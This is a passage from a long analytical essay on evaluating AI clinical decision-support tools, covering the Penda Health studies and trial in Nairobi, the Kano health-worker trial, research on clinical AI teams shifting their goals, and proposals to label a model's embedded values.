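Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. The study compared the 57 of them who took part with 49 colleagues who did not have the tool. It ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and the main results cover March and April, when the coaching was under way. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. The larger figure seems to come from swapped digits, since the paper lists 20,589 visits with the tool and OpenAI lists 20,859.

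The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Errors in | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 14 |

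These are relative reductions. For treatment, the figures imply that physicians found an error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

Active deployment may well work, and Korom and colleagues take the larger effects in the main period as evidence that it does. But Penda had also improved the prompts and speed by then, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap. Only clinicians who had the tool received coaching, so the study compares the tool plus coaching with neither. Clinicians who hear every week how they compare with their peers might improve a little without any AI.

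Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first check came back red also fell during the study, from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that the model was less likely to mark red, which would produce the same fall. Their notes were already longer than the other group's at the start, and grew from about 500 characters to 600.

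The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, and they often disagreed. Pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29 for agreement on whether a visit contained an error, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one. Longer notes are a greater concern because they could make the same care look better.

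The estimated benefits were larger when OpenAI's models, rather than physicians, rated the records. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had edited their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model then graded those notes.

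OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and reporting. It also advised Penda on developing the tool, which runs on OpenAI's model. Seven of the 18 authors work for OpenAI and ten work for Penda. These interests make an independent test more valuable, although random assignment, blinded raters and published analysis code limit how much the interests could have affected the numbers.

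The study found no clear benefit to patients. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients then seek care outside Penda can also be a misleading guide to the quality of their care. Those who, in the physicians' view, had been given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

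Penda's safety reports include two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool, which had been running silently and had recorded several red alerts that nobody saw. An infant with low oxygen died in the group whose clinicians had access, during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Penda's reviewers thought that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths. Silent runs are usually safe, but withholding the model's advice can harm a patient when the advice is right.

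### The randomised trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors work for Penda and hold stock options in it.

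The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event.

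Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which suggests that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data fit a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

The records were better with the tool, as in the earlier study. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. Prescribing changed little. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and the physicians found no clear difference in how often antibiotic use was correct. Clinicians with the tool diagnosed no more new cases of high blood pressure.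 Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw percentages, 2.2% against 2.0%, favour working without the tool, while the adjusted odds ratio favours working with it. The same data can produce both results if the two groups' patients came from different clinics. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two clinics.

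| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In an example of Simpson's paradox, the tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic but appears to raise it overall, because most of the patients seen with the tool went to clinic A, where failure is more common.

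Patients in the trial's two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 8.6% of the others, while Pipeline supplied 1.9% of the patients seen with the tool and 13% of the others. Clinics can differ in how sick their patients are and how likely those patients are to return if they don't recover, and some clinicians see harder cases than others. The adjusted analysis allows for these differences by giving each clinic and each clinician its own baseline rate. Since the adjustment reversed the result, the tool group probably had more of its patients at clinics or with clinicians that had high failure rates.

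The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it rests on few events. The 103 clinicians had 196 failures between them, an average of fewer than two each, which provides little information about any clinician's baseline. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these are not separate confirmations, because they calculated the estimates with a method that pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

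### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. They considered the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

The 71.6% figure describes the clinicians' responses to the alerts, though readers could easily mistake it for a rating of the AI. The counts in the trial's flow diagram show which responses the panel objected to.

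| What the clinician did | Alerts | Panel thought it justified | Panel thought it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

In 701 of the 716 cases, the clinician had ignored at least part of the advice. In the other 15, the clinician had followed advice that the panel thought they should have questioned. The 72% figure also covers only visits with a red alert, so it isn't an error rate for all the clinicians' decisions.

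By the panel's standard, 92% of the outright refusals were mistakes, so a model that learned from these clinicians' overrides would mostly learn errors. But the panel had only the records, which may omit a good reason for refusing, such as a pharmacy having run out of the drug. The panel's physicians had also seen the model's advice before they judged the response, which may have made departures from it look worse. Partial responses are especially hard to judge this way, because a clinician who followed the two most important suggestions out of five may have done most of what mattered.

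### Better records, no detected gain for patients

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They say failures were rarer than expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, as they had planned for. They were instead optimistic about the size of the benefit. Their adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is the true effect, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it, after their allowance for patients who share a clinician.

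The true effect may well be smaller. Suppose treatment errors cause every failure and each error is equally dangerous. Cutting errors by 13%, as in the 2025 study, would then cut failures by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.74%. A trial would need about 130,000 patients to detect that difference, by the same calculation as for hospital alert tests. Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the trial, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000.

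Most patients recover whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet in the trial only 2% of patients did badly within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, makes the same point in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Many common illnesses clear up without treatment, so better reasoning may barely change what happens to the patient. An unnecessary antibiotic or a missing follow-up plan is still an error, but the harm may come later or affect someone else, as it does when bacteria become resistant.

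A less comfortable possibility is that the tool improved the records more than the care. The software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the notes, so the physicians may sometimes have been giving good marks to text the model had written. The unchanged prescribing and diagnosis rates fit this explanation. They don't prove it, because some of the comparisons involved few patients (only 315 had a high fever), and cases like the infant's heart defect show that an alert can change what a clinician does. Some of the gain was probably only on paper. Reviewers who never met the patients can't say how much, which is a reason to use on-site physicians and laboratory tests, as Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did in Nigeria for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

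The two groups may also have been more alike than planned. They worked in the same buildings and could pick up each other's habits. Some of the clinicians without the tool had probably used version 2 until a few days earlier. If clinicians learn from the alerts, as Korom and colleagues believe, these clinicians would have carried some of the benefit into the comparison group. Penda also already ran regular audits and peer review, so it had less room to improve than an ordinary clinic.

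Clinicians followed only a fifth of the red alerts in full. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to know how it performs in routine care. That is a sensible question, but it differs from whether patients benefit when clinicians act on good advice.

Penda had largely decided to keep the tool before the trial results came out. After the 2025 study, Korom told Time that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". The model costs about four cents per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8 in model fees, before staff time and engineering. With no sign of serious harm so far, keeping the tool is reasonable even though its benefit is unproven.

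A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but the physicians already approved of 92% of what the red alerts recommended, so there is more to gain from improving how clinicians respond to them. The coaching in 2025 halved the share of visits left in red, but nobody yet knows how much patients benefited. Penda could find out by giving every clinician the tool, coaching a randomly chosen group, and measuring treatment failure as well as the colour of the final check.

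## Who judges whether advice helped: a trial in Kano, Nigeria

In Nairobi, physicians who read the records saw an improvement that Agweyu and colleagues could not detect in the patients themselves. In Kano, northern Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues tested how much such a judgement depends on who makes it by assessing the same AI advice in four ways. They asked the health workers who received it, had physicians examine the same patients, ran laboratory tests, and sent some of the notes to academic physicians who had never met the patients.

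### Two plans for every patient

The study ran from 30 January to 26 May 2025 at two private clinics. Its 21 health workers were community health extension workers, who train for three years, mainly in outreach and basic care, and sometimes run rural public clinics without a doctor. Each visit went as follows:

1. A health worker saw the patient and wrote a note with the symptoms, a diagnosis and a plan. The plan could be conditional, for example a malaria drug only if a malaria test came back positive.
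2. The records software sent the note to a language model, which commented on it at once.
3. The worker revised the plan or left it as it was.
4. A physician saw the patient separately, wrote another plan and provided the actual treatment. The researchers had asked patients to repeat everything they had told the worker.
5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them.
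6. Once the results were in, the physician rated the worker's two plans without knowing which one the model had influenced.

The trial used a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to its registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). The model was prompted to act as a supervising physician, keep its comments short, recommend only tests the clinic could do, and assume the patient would not come back.

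The same worker planned each patient's care twice, so the comparison is not affected by differences in how sick the patients were, which complicated the Nairobi trial. A few hundred patients are therefore enough for a fairly precise comparison. However, the assisted plan was always a second draft, so any improvement could come partly from the worker reconsidering the case.

The study covered 660 visits, but the researchers used the physicians' ratings from only the last 491. Until 25 February, a software error showed every physician the unassisted plan first. Physicians tended to rate whichever plan they read first more harshly, so the early ratings would have been biased in the AI's favour. The researchers used all 660 visits for comparisons that did not depend on a physician's opinion.

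### The workers and the physicians down the corridor

The workers said the advice had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They changed the prescriptions in 54% of their notes, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question said the model's advice had contained errors. They may have reported so few at the time because the software made them explain each one.

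The on-site physicians judged that 64% of the unassisted plans contained an error, and that about 40% left out a diagnosis, a medicine or an instruction the patient needed. The advice lowered the share of plans with an error by 0.9 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of four points to a rise of two, so the study rules out a large improvement by this measure. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points and the share with missing instructions by 2.2, while tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. For about half the patients, the physicians thought the two plans equally harmful. When they preferred one, they chose the unassisted plan almost as often as the assisted one.

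They also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan, by comparing its mistakes with reference errors. Giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic counts as a loss of about five hours, and leaving a child's malaria untreated counts as 11 weeks. Under the unassisted plans, patients would have lost about six weeks on average. The advice reduced this by six days, but the margin of error was about four weeks either way, because a few very serious mistakes dominate the average. The share of plans that risked long-term harm fell by 0.9 percentage points from 8.6%, which would be well worth having if real but could be due to chance.

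### The same 59 patients, read from the notes

The academic physicians had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them reviewed each of 59 patients, who were chosen because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The table compares both groups' ratings of the plans for these patients.

| Effect of the AI advice, in percentage points | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
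|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans that risk short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans that risk long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Lead of the assisted plan when asked which does less harm | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All the academics' figures are statistically significant and none of the on-site physicians' are. That alone does not prove that the groups disagreed, since 59 patients is a small sample. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, chance could explain the gap in the first row but probably not the gap in the last. The two groups also agreed little about individual notes, and their agreement on whether a plan risked short-term harm was barely above chance.

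The researchers read through the cases and found that much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In one example, a woman had a painful leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model's advice to the worker was to measure her blood pressure again, treat it if it was still high, and be careful with naproxen, a painkiller that can raise it. The academics gave much more credit for this kind of advice than the on-site physicians did.

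Either group could be right. High blood pressure causes strokes and heart attacks years later, and the academics may have understood that risk better. The physicians who met the patients may have doubted that someone who came in about a sore leg would take tablets every day for life. The researchers had also taken a side. Their prompt instructed the model to mention high blood pressure only when there were signs of severe heart trouble, "as it is a low priority". Some of the advice that most impressed the academics therefore went against those instructions.

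### What the laboratory found

The table shows how many patients with and without each condition would have been tested under each plan. Patients with no relevant symptoms count as not having the condition.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Of these, tested under the worker's plan, before → after advice | Tested by the physician | Tests on patients without it, before → after advice | Same, by the physician |
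|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 → 12 | 9 | 300 → 278 | 129 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 → 3 | 3 | 25 → 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 → 5 | 4 | 37 → 60 | 16 |

The model's advice against malaria tests was right, because the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, and the workers were ordering a test for more than half their patients. The one case lost after the advice was the worker's mistake. The model's advice was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

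For the other two conditions, the advice led to more tests but hardly any more diagnoses. The 14 extra urine tests, at about 50 cents each, found one more infection for about $7, which may be good value if the infection would otherwise have gone untreated. The 24 extra anaemia tests also found one more case, or about 4%, compared with 11% of all the adults screened, so the model's advice did not direct testing to the patients most likely to be anaemic.

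Treatment barely changed. When the researchers checked each plan against the test results, they found the wrong treatment for a condition about 7% of the time. The rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with the advice, a difference within the margin of error.

### The worker as a filter

Hospitals and developers often rely on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. The researchers had trained the Kano workers for this role by telling them that the advice might be wrong and that they should adopt only what they agreed with.

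The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to classify each one by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. They classified 53% as bringing the plan closer, 35% as moving it further away, and the rest as having no clear effect. Workers followed 34% of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. The researchers conclude that workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out good advice.

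Dividing the number of recommendations followed by the number given, for each type, produces a less uniform picture.

| Type of recommendation | Number per patient | Followed, if it moved the plan closer | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.97 | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.92 | 48% | 45% |
| Instructions for the patient | 0.64 | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 1.16 | 24% | 23% |
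| All | 3.76 | 37% | 34% |

The workers were quite good at rejecting poor instructions for patients. They showed some ability to judge prescriptions but almost none to judge tests. The overall figures look worse than those for prescriptions because the most common type of recommendation was to question or examine the patient further. Most of these recommendations would have brought the note closer to the physician's, but workers acted on fewer than a quarter of them.

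This helps to explain why the plans improved so little. For prescriptions and tests together, the workers made 0.43 changes per patient towards the physician's plan and 0.37 away from it, a net gain of one change for every 16 patients. Before the advice, 81% of the workers' plans included a prescription that the physician's did not, and 66% lacked one that the physician's included, so a gain this small is barely noticeable.

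Coaching the workers to accept more advice, as Penda Health did in Nairobi, would have led them to accept more bad advice as well as good. It might have made sense for the questions about symptoms, which were mostly helpful but which the workers mostly ignored. For tests, the advice itself was the problem, because more of it led away from the physician's choice than towards it.

### What nobody wrote down

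Suppose a woman tells a health worker that she is always tired. The worker doesn't ask about her periods, writes down "stress", and recommends rest and vitamins. The model suggests adding the vitamin dose, a list of warning signs and a follow-up date, and the worker adds all three. A reviewer who sees only the worker's notes will probably prefer the second version, because it is more complete and its parts fit together. A physician who asks about her periods learns that she has been bleeding heavily for months and probably needs iron, and so judges the two plans almost equally wrong.

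Even a careful reviewer, like the one in this example, can miss a symptom that the worker never asked about, because the written note doesn't mention it. The note lets a reader check whether the treatment fits the diagnosis and whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms listed. The language model has the same limitation because it works from the same note.

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this handicap mattered. In each worker's original note, they replaced the symptoms and examination findings with those the physician had recorded, left the worker's diagnosis and plan unchanged, and reran the model with the same prompt. Its advice on tests improved, with recommendations that agreed with the physician rising from 37 to 47 per 100 patients and those that disagreed falling from 49 to 42. Its advice on prescriptions did not clearly change. Across all types of recommendation, the model still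 made more than one per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

As far as this test can show, missing information was therefore only part of the problem. The physicians' notes may have been incomplete too, since a doctor who can see that a child is alert and playing may not write it down. The model may also have interpreted the same symptoms differently from the physicians.

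The missing information cannot fully explain why the academics were more enthusiastic. They had the physician's note, all the test results and both of the worker's versions, which is more than a reviewer of records usually gets. The researchers also had GPT-5 rate the harm from the plans in the main sample. Its ratings showed no significant improvement from the advice, although it too had only written material. The academics' opinion of blood pressure treatment and the unusual cases they were given probably account for some of the difference.

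### How far to trust the on-site physicians

In the analysis plan they published before the trial, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the on-site physicians had the best information about the patients but could also make mistakes. The laboratory results support this. The physicians' plans missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 12 of the 15 with urinary infections. They also missed more malaria than the workers, who tested far more people. If the model gave better advice than the physician's plan, the researchers would have classified it as a step in the wrong direction. The academics found serious errors in the physicians' care of only two of the 59 patients, but they were working from the physicians' own notes.

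The physicians could also sometimes tell which plan was AI-assisted. When they guessed, they were right 58% of the time, and they gave better ratings to plans they believed the AI had influenced. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

A larger uncertainty is how the workers would have behaved if they had been responsible for the patients. For ethical reasons, they did not treat anyone or order any tests. No patient asked them for an antibiotic, and they faced no consequences for accepting a bad recommendation. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in slides that also share the registration's title, add that the workers were better trained than average. The patients were unusual too, as the workers said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of them to a physician. Advice might help more in the simpler cases that such workers normally handle alone, or when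 given to less experienced staff. A current model might also give better advice, since o1-mini is now more than two years old.

In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that AI support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion is reasonable for a study of one early model at two clinics, but it is a weak basis for deciding against newer tools. The study's evidence about how to judge such tools will probably stay useful for longer than its findings about this one.

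### Choosing a judge for the next version

Suppose the Kano team is choosing between two revisions of its prompt. With the first, the model makes sure every note covers warning signs, follow-up and the exact dose. With the second, the model has the worker ask two more questions before the model comments on the plan. The first will make nearly every note fuller, while the second will change most notes little but occasionally uncover something like the tired woman's bleeding. If the team chooses by ratings from people who read only the workers' notes, it will probably pick the first. It could repeat this for several rounds and get better ratings each time, while patients got the same treatment as before.

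Doctors' ratings are often a better guide than an automatic score, as the fertility study suggested when its reviewers preferred the model with the lower reward. But the Kano results show that two groups of doctors can favour different changes to a tool. Satisfying the academics would mean deleting the instruction to treat high blood pressure as a low priority, while satisfying the on-site physicians might mean enforcing it more strictly. Averaging the two sets of ratings would hide this disagreement without settling what the tool is for.

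Having a physician examine every patient a second time is too expensive for routine use. A developer could use written reviews to reject poor versions, then have physicians see a random sample of patients before adopting a new version. Laboratory tests can check the conditions they cover. For high blood pressure, what mattered most was whether patients would start the tablets and still be taking them months later, and neither group of physicians could observe that. A clinic could find out by phoning patients and measuring their blood pressure again.

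## When the stated goal is changed to fit the tool

When a tool falls short of its goal, the team can revise either the tool or the goal. Changing the goal is quicker and sometimes right, because people often find out what they need only after trying something. But it can also leave the original problem unsolved while the tool appears to succeed.

Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, investigated why researchers keep building decision-support tools that cannot achieve the researchers' own aims. They searched two databases for papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 and found ten that described developing a model using free text from patients' records, such as doctors' notes and referral letters.

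### From the clinical goal to an ideal target

For each paper, Kernahan and colleagues took the clinical goal from the introduction, where researchers usually explain why clinicians need the tool, and noted how the tool was meant to help. From this they worked out what the model should predict and where the correct answers for training should come from, such as a specialist's judgement, a laboratory result or a guideline. They called this the ideal target and compared it with the variable the paper's researchers had used. Where a paper did not state what the model should predict, they inferred it from the tool's purpose, so the comparison involves some judgement.

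Three of the ten designs failed it.

| Design | Clinical goal | Ideal target | Target used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, Netherlands | Send each patient to the treatment that will help most | The best treatment for that patient | The treatment staff chose |
| Ear, nose and throat referrals, Australia | Rank referrals by official urgency criteria, and do it faster | The urgency category under the criteria | The category staff gave, whether or not it followed the criteria |
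| Depression during cancer treatment | Find depression that cancer doctors miss | Whether the patient was depressed | Whether anyone had diagnosed depression |

Kernahan and colleagues saw no mismatch in the other seven papers, but they may have missed one because they didn't have the data. Ten papers are also too few to show how common the problem is.

de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, built the depression model. As with Epic's first sepsis model, the training data counted patients as healthy if nobody had noticed their illness. According to Kernahan and colleagues, the team tried several substitutes for a diagnosis, but none worked well enough to use.

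### The best treatment for back pain

About 95% of people with low back pain have no clear physical cause for it, so a diagnosis rarely determines which treatment to try. In *Natural Language Processing of Referral Letters for Machine Learning–Based Triaging of Patients*, Fudickar, Bantel and colleagues (2024) used records from a spine centre in Groningen. Before each patient's first appointment, one of four physician assistants chose among rehabilitation, pain treatment by an anaesthetist, neurosurgery, and a minimal option such as advice. The researchers trained models to predict that choice, first from questionnaires alone and then from questionnaires plus information from the referral letters.

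They measured accuracy with the F1-score, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of cases it finds. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing among four equally common options gives about 0.25. Adding the letters raised the best model's score from 0.355 to 0.535.

The gain came from two details in the letters, whether the referring doctor had asked for rehabilitation and whether they had asked for an anaesthetist's treatment, such as a nerve block. By the paper's counts, the assistants followed about three-quarters of the requests for rehabilitation and 70% of those for anaesthetic treatment. So the model had partly learned to pass on the referring doctor's request. This helps predict the assistant's decision, but not whether a nerve block will relieve the patient's pain.

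The researchers also extracted what patients hoped for, most often less pain or better functioning. These goals did not help predict the assistants' choices, so the researchers left them out of the final models. If the models had been built to predict whether the treatment helped, the patients' goals might have mattered a good deal.

Fudickar and colleagues acknowledged in their discussion that they could not tell whether the assistants had chosen the best treatment or whether it had worked. But in the abstract they concluded that the letters make models more accurate at "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients". They added that accuracy was still too low for clinical use, a warning that Kernahan and colleagues do not quote. The warning is fair, but it wrongly implies that higher accuracy is the remedy, because a perfectly accurate version of this model would only reproduce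 the decisions of four physician assistants.

### How urgent is a referral?

Public hospitals in Queensland sort referrals into three categories, to be seen within a month, three months or a year, and the state publishes criteria for doing this consistently. In *Artificial intelligence in medical referrals triage based on Clinical Prioritization Criteria*, Abdel-Hafez, Jones and colleagues (2023) wanted a tool that would suggest a category, save clinicians time and give patients equitable access in line with the criteria.

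Kernahan and colleagues had 17,378 referrals to ear, nose and throat departments, but fewer than one in ten named the criterion that applied, such as the one for hearing loss. For the rest, the software had to predict the criterion before it could predict the category. The categories in the data came from past decisions, which did not always follow the criteria. The researchers report that relabelling the referrals by hand would have taken more time than the project had.

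The predictions matched the recorded categories 53.8% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because a mismatch could be the model's error or the clinician's. Suppose staff had followed the criteria for 70 of every 100 referrals. A model that applied the criteria perfectly would agree with staff on only those 70, while one that copied all their habits would agree on all 100. A developer who kept revising the model to raise agreement would end up with the second model, and waiting times would stay as unequal as before.

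That left the goal of saving time. But clinicians would still make the final decision, and if they disagreed with nearly half the suggestions, they would have to read most of the letters anyway. Kernahan and colleagues point out that the teams that made efficiency their goal instead did not discuss whether it was achievable, or even desirable, without better decisions.

### Why the work continued

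In all three cases, the researchers chose the target based on the data they already had. They described what a better dataset would contain, but creating it would have taken too much time or money. Kernahan and colleagues found that other goals then justified carrying on. Some were the easier parts of the original goal, such as doing the same triage faster. Others were technical, such as finding out whether referral letters improve a prediction. A team can test that with almost any target, as long as the models with and without the letters both use it. The researchers also had goals of their own, such as publishing the first use of a method on a new problem.

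The summaries of these tools then left out their limits. Abdel-Hafez and colleagues described their tool as categorising referrals "based on clinical prioritization criteria", and de Hond and colleagues described theirs as identifying patients at risk of depression. Kernahan and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate but misleading, because they omit where the training answers came from. The developers of the cost-predicting tools did much the same when they called their output "health risk". A team that builds on such a summary may never learn that the original problem remains. Kernahan and colleagues call such a problem "orphaned".

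Their evidence that anyone changed a goal is weaker. Researchers write introductions after the work is done, and often use them to explain why the topic matters rather than what the study will achieve. The stated objective of the back-pain study was to measure what referral letters add, and it did that. The clinical goal may only have been the reason for doing the study. For a hospital manager who reads just the abstract, though, the result is the same as if the goal had been changed.

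### When the new goal is better

Holding every team to its first goal would be a mistake. Designers routinely revise a goal when they learn that they misunderstood the problem, as Kernahan and colleagues accept. For example, the doctors who used Epic's sepsis alarm turned out to want help choosing the next test.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to judging tools mainly by whether clinicians trust them, accept their advice and do better at the task the AI was trained on, because that task may be only a small part of what the clinician is trying to do. In a study that scores only the diagnosis, a wrong suggestion from the AI counts as misleading the doctor, but on a real ward it might prompt the doctor to order a test or bring the patient back sooner, which could help the patient. Clinicians also find uses that nobody planned, such as showing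 an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

After intensive-care clinicians tried the rebuilt AI Clinician and found that much of its advice did not fit how they worked, the team stopped concentrating on treatment recommendations and looked for more useful roles for AI. If the team had kept its original goal, it would probably have spent its time improving advice that few clinicians wanted.

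This is a position paper, so it gives examples of the unplanned value tools provide but does not measure how much there is. Read loosely, its argument could also excuse any failure, since almost every tool is useful to somebody for something. But Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues also want researchers to decide which behaviour they hope to see and then test for it in realistic conditions, and a tool can fail that test.

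### Telling learning from drift

Three questions help to separate a team that has learned something from one whose goal has drifted towards whatever its tool can do.

| Question | Suggests learning | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the new goal? | Users or patients, after trying the tool | Developers, after seeing what the data allowed |
| Did the measure of success change with it? | Yes, to one the tool could fail | No, or only to one it had already passed |
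| Is the original need still recorded as unmet? | Yes, where the next team will see it | No, or only deep in the discussion |

Suppose a hospital buys a model to warn nurses when patients deteriorate overnight, but the warnings come too late. The nurses notice that its ranked list helps them decide whom to see first at the start of a shift. The hospital learns from the trial by adopting this use, measuring how soon the sickest patients are seen, and keeping late warnings on its list of unsolved problems. At another hospital with the same software, the vendor suggests the same use after disappointing results, but everyone keeps quoting the model's AUROC. The next annual report lists overnight deterioration as dealt with, although those patients are no safer and nobody is working on the problem.

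Real cases are usually mixed. SepsisLab does well on the first question because clinicians had asked for help with tests. It does less well on the second because its designers measured how much the suggested tests improved the model's predictions rather than whether doctors diagnosed sepsis sooner. The back-pain study reports the unmet need, but not in its abstract.

A request from users does not by itself justify changing the goal. When Penda Health eased its red-alert standard in Nairobi, clinicians had good reason to want fewer interruptions, but the gaps in patients' histories remained. Staff can ask for a tool that makes their day easier without making patients healthier, and users also include a hospital's finance department. The other two questions matter most in these cases, because the people who benefit from the new goal may not be the ones who had the original problem.

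### A label for a model's values

These questions are easier to answer if someone has recorded the tool's objectives. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) proposes doing this with a label called Values In the Model. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*.

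In one of the paper's examples, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A tool shaped by a hospital that charges for each procedure recommends an MRI, while an insurer's tool recommends waiting and suggests physiotherapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, and neither tool's output would reveal the financial interest behind it.

To fill in a label, testers would give the tool a large set of written cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers, ethicists and others would already have answered the same cases. The label would show how often the tool's answers matched the majority answer in each group, so a buyer might learn that they usually match those of insurers and often differ from those of patients. The developer would also list on the label any viewpoint it had deliberately built in, for example by training the tool to recommend more procedures.

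The label would therefore show the values of groups, and a particular patient may disagree with most other patients. Some groups have no clear majority. In another of the paper's cases, a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses food supplements, and clinicians must decide whether to feed her by tube against her will. Of the clinicians asked, 53% put preventing harm first and 47% put her autonomy first. The tool's label would be almost the same whether it recommended tube feeding or not.

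Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, carried out something close to a first trial of the idea, and some of them also worked on the label proposal. They gave 12 language models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Physicians had marked whether each option promoted or violated four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. The researchers then estimated how much weight w each decision-maker gave to each value v from

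log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ wᵥ × Δᵥ,

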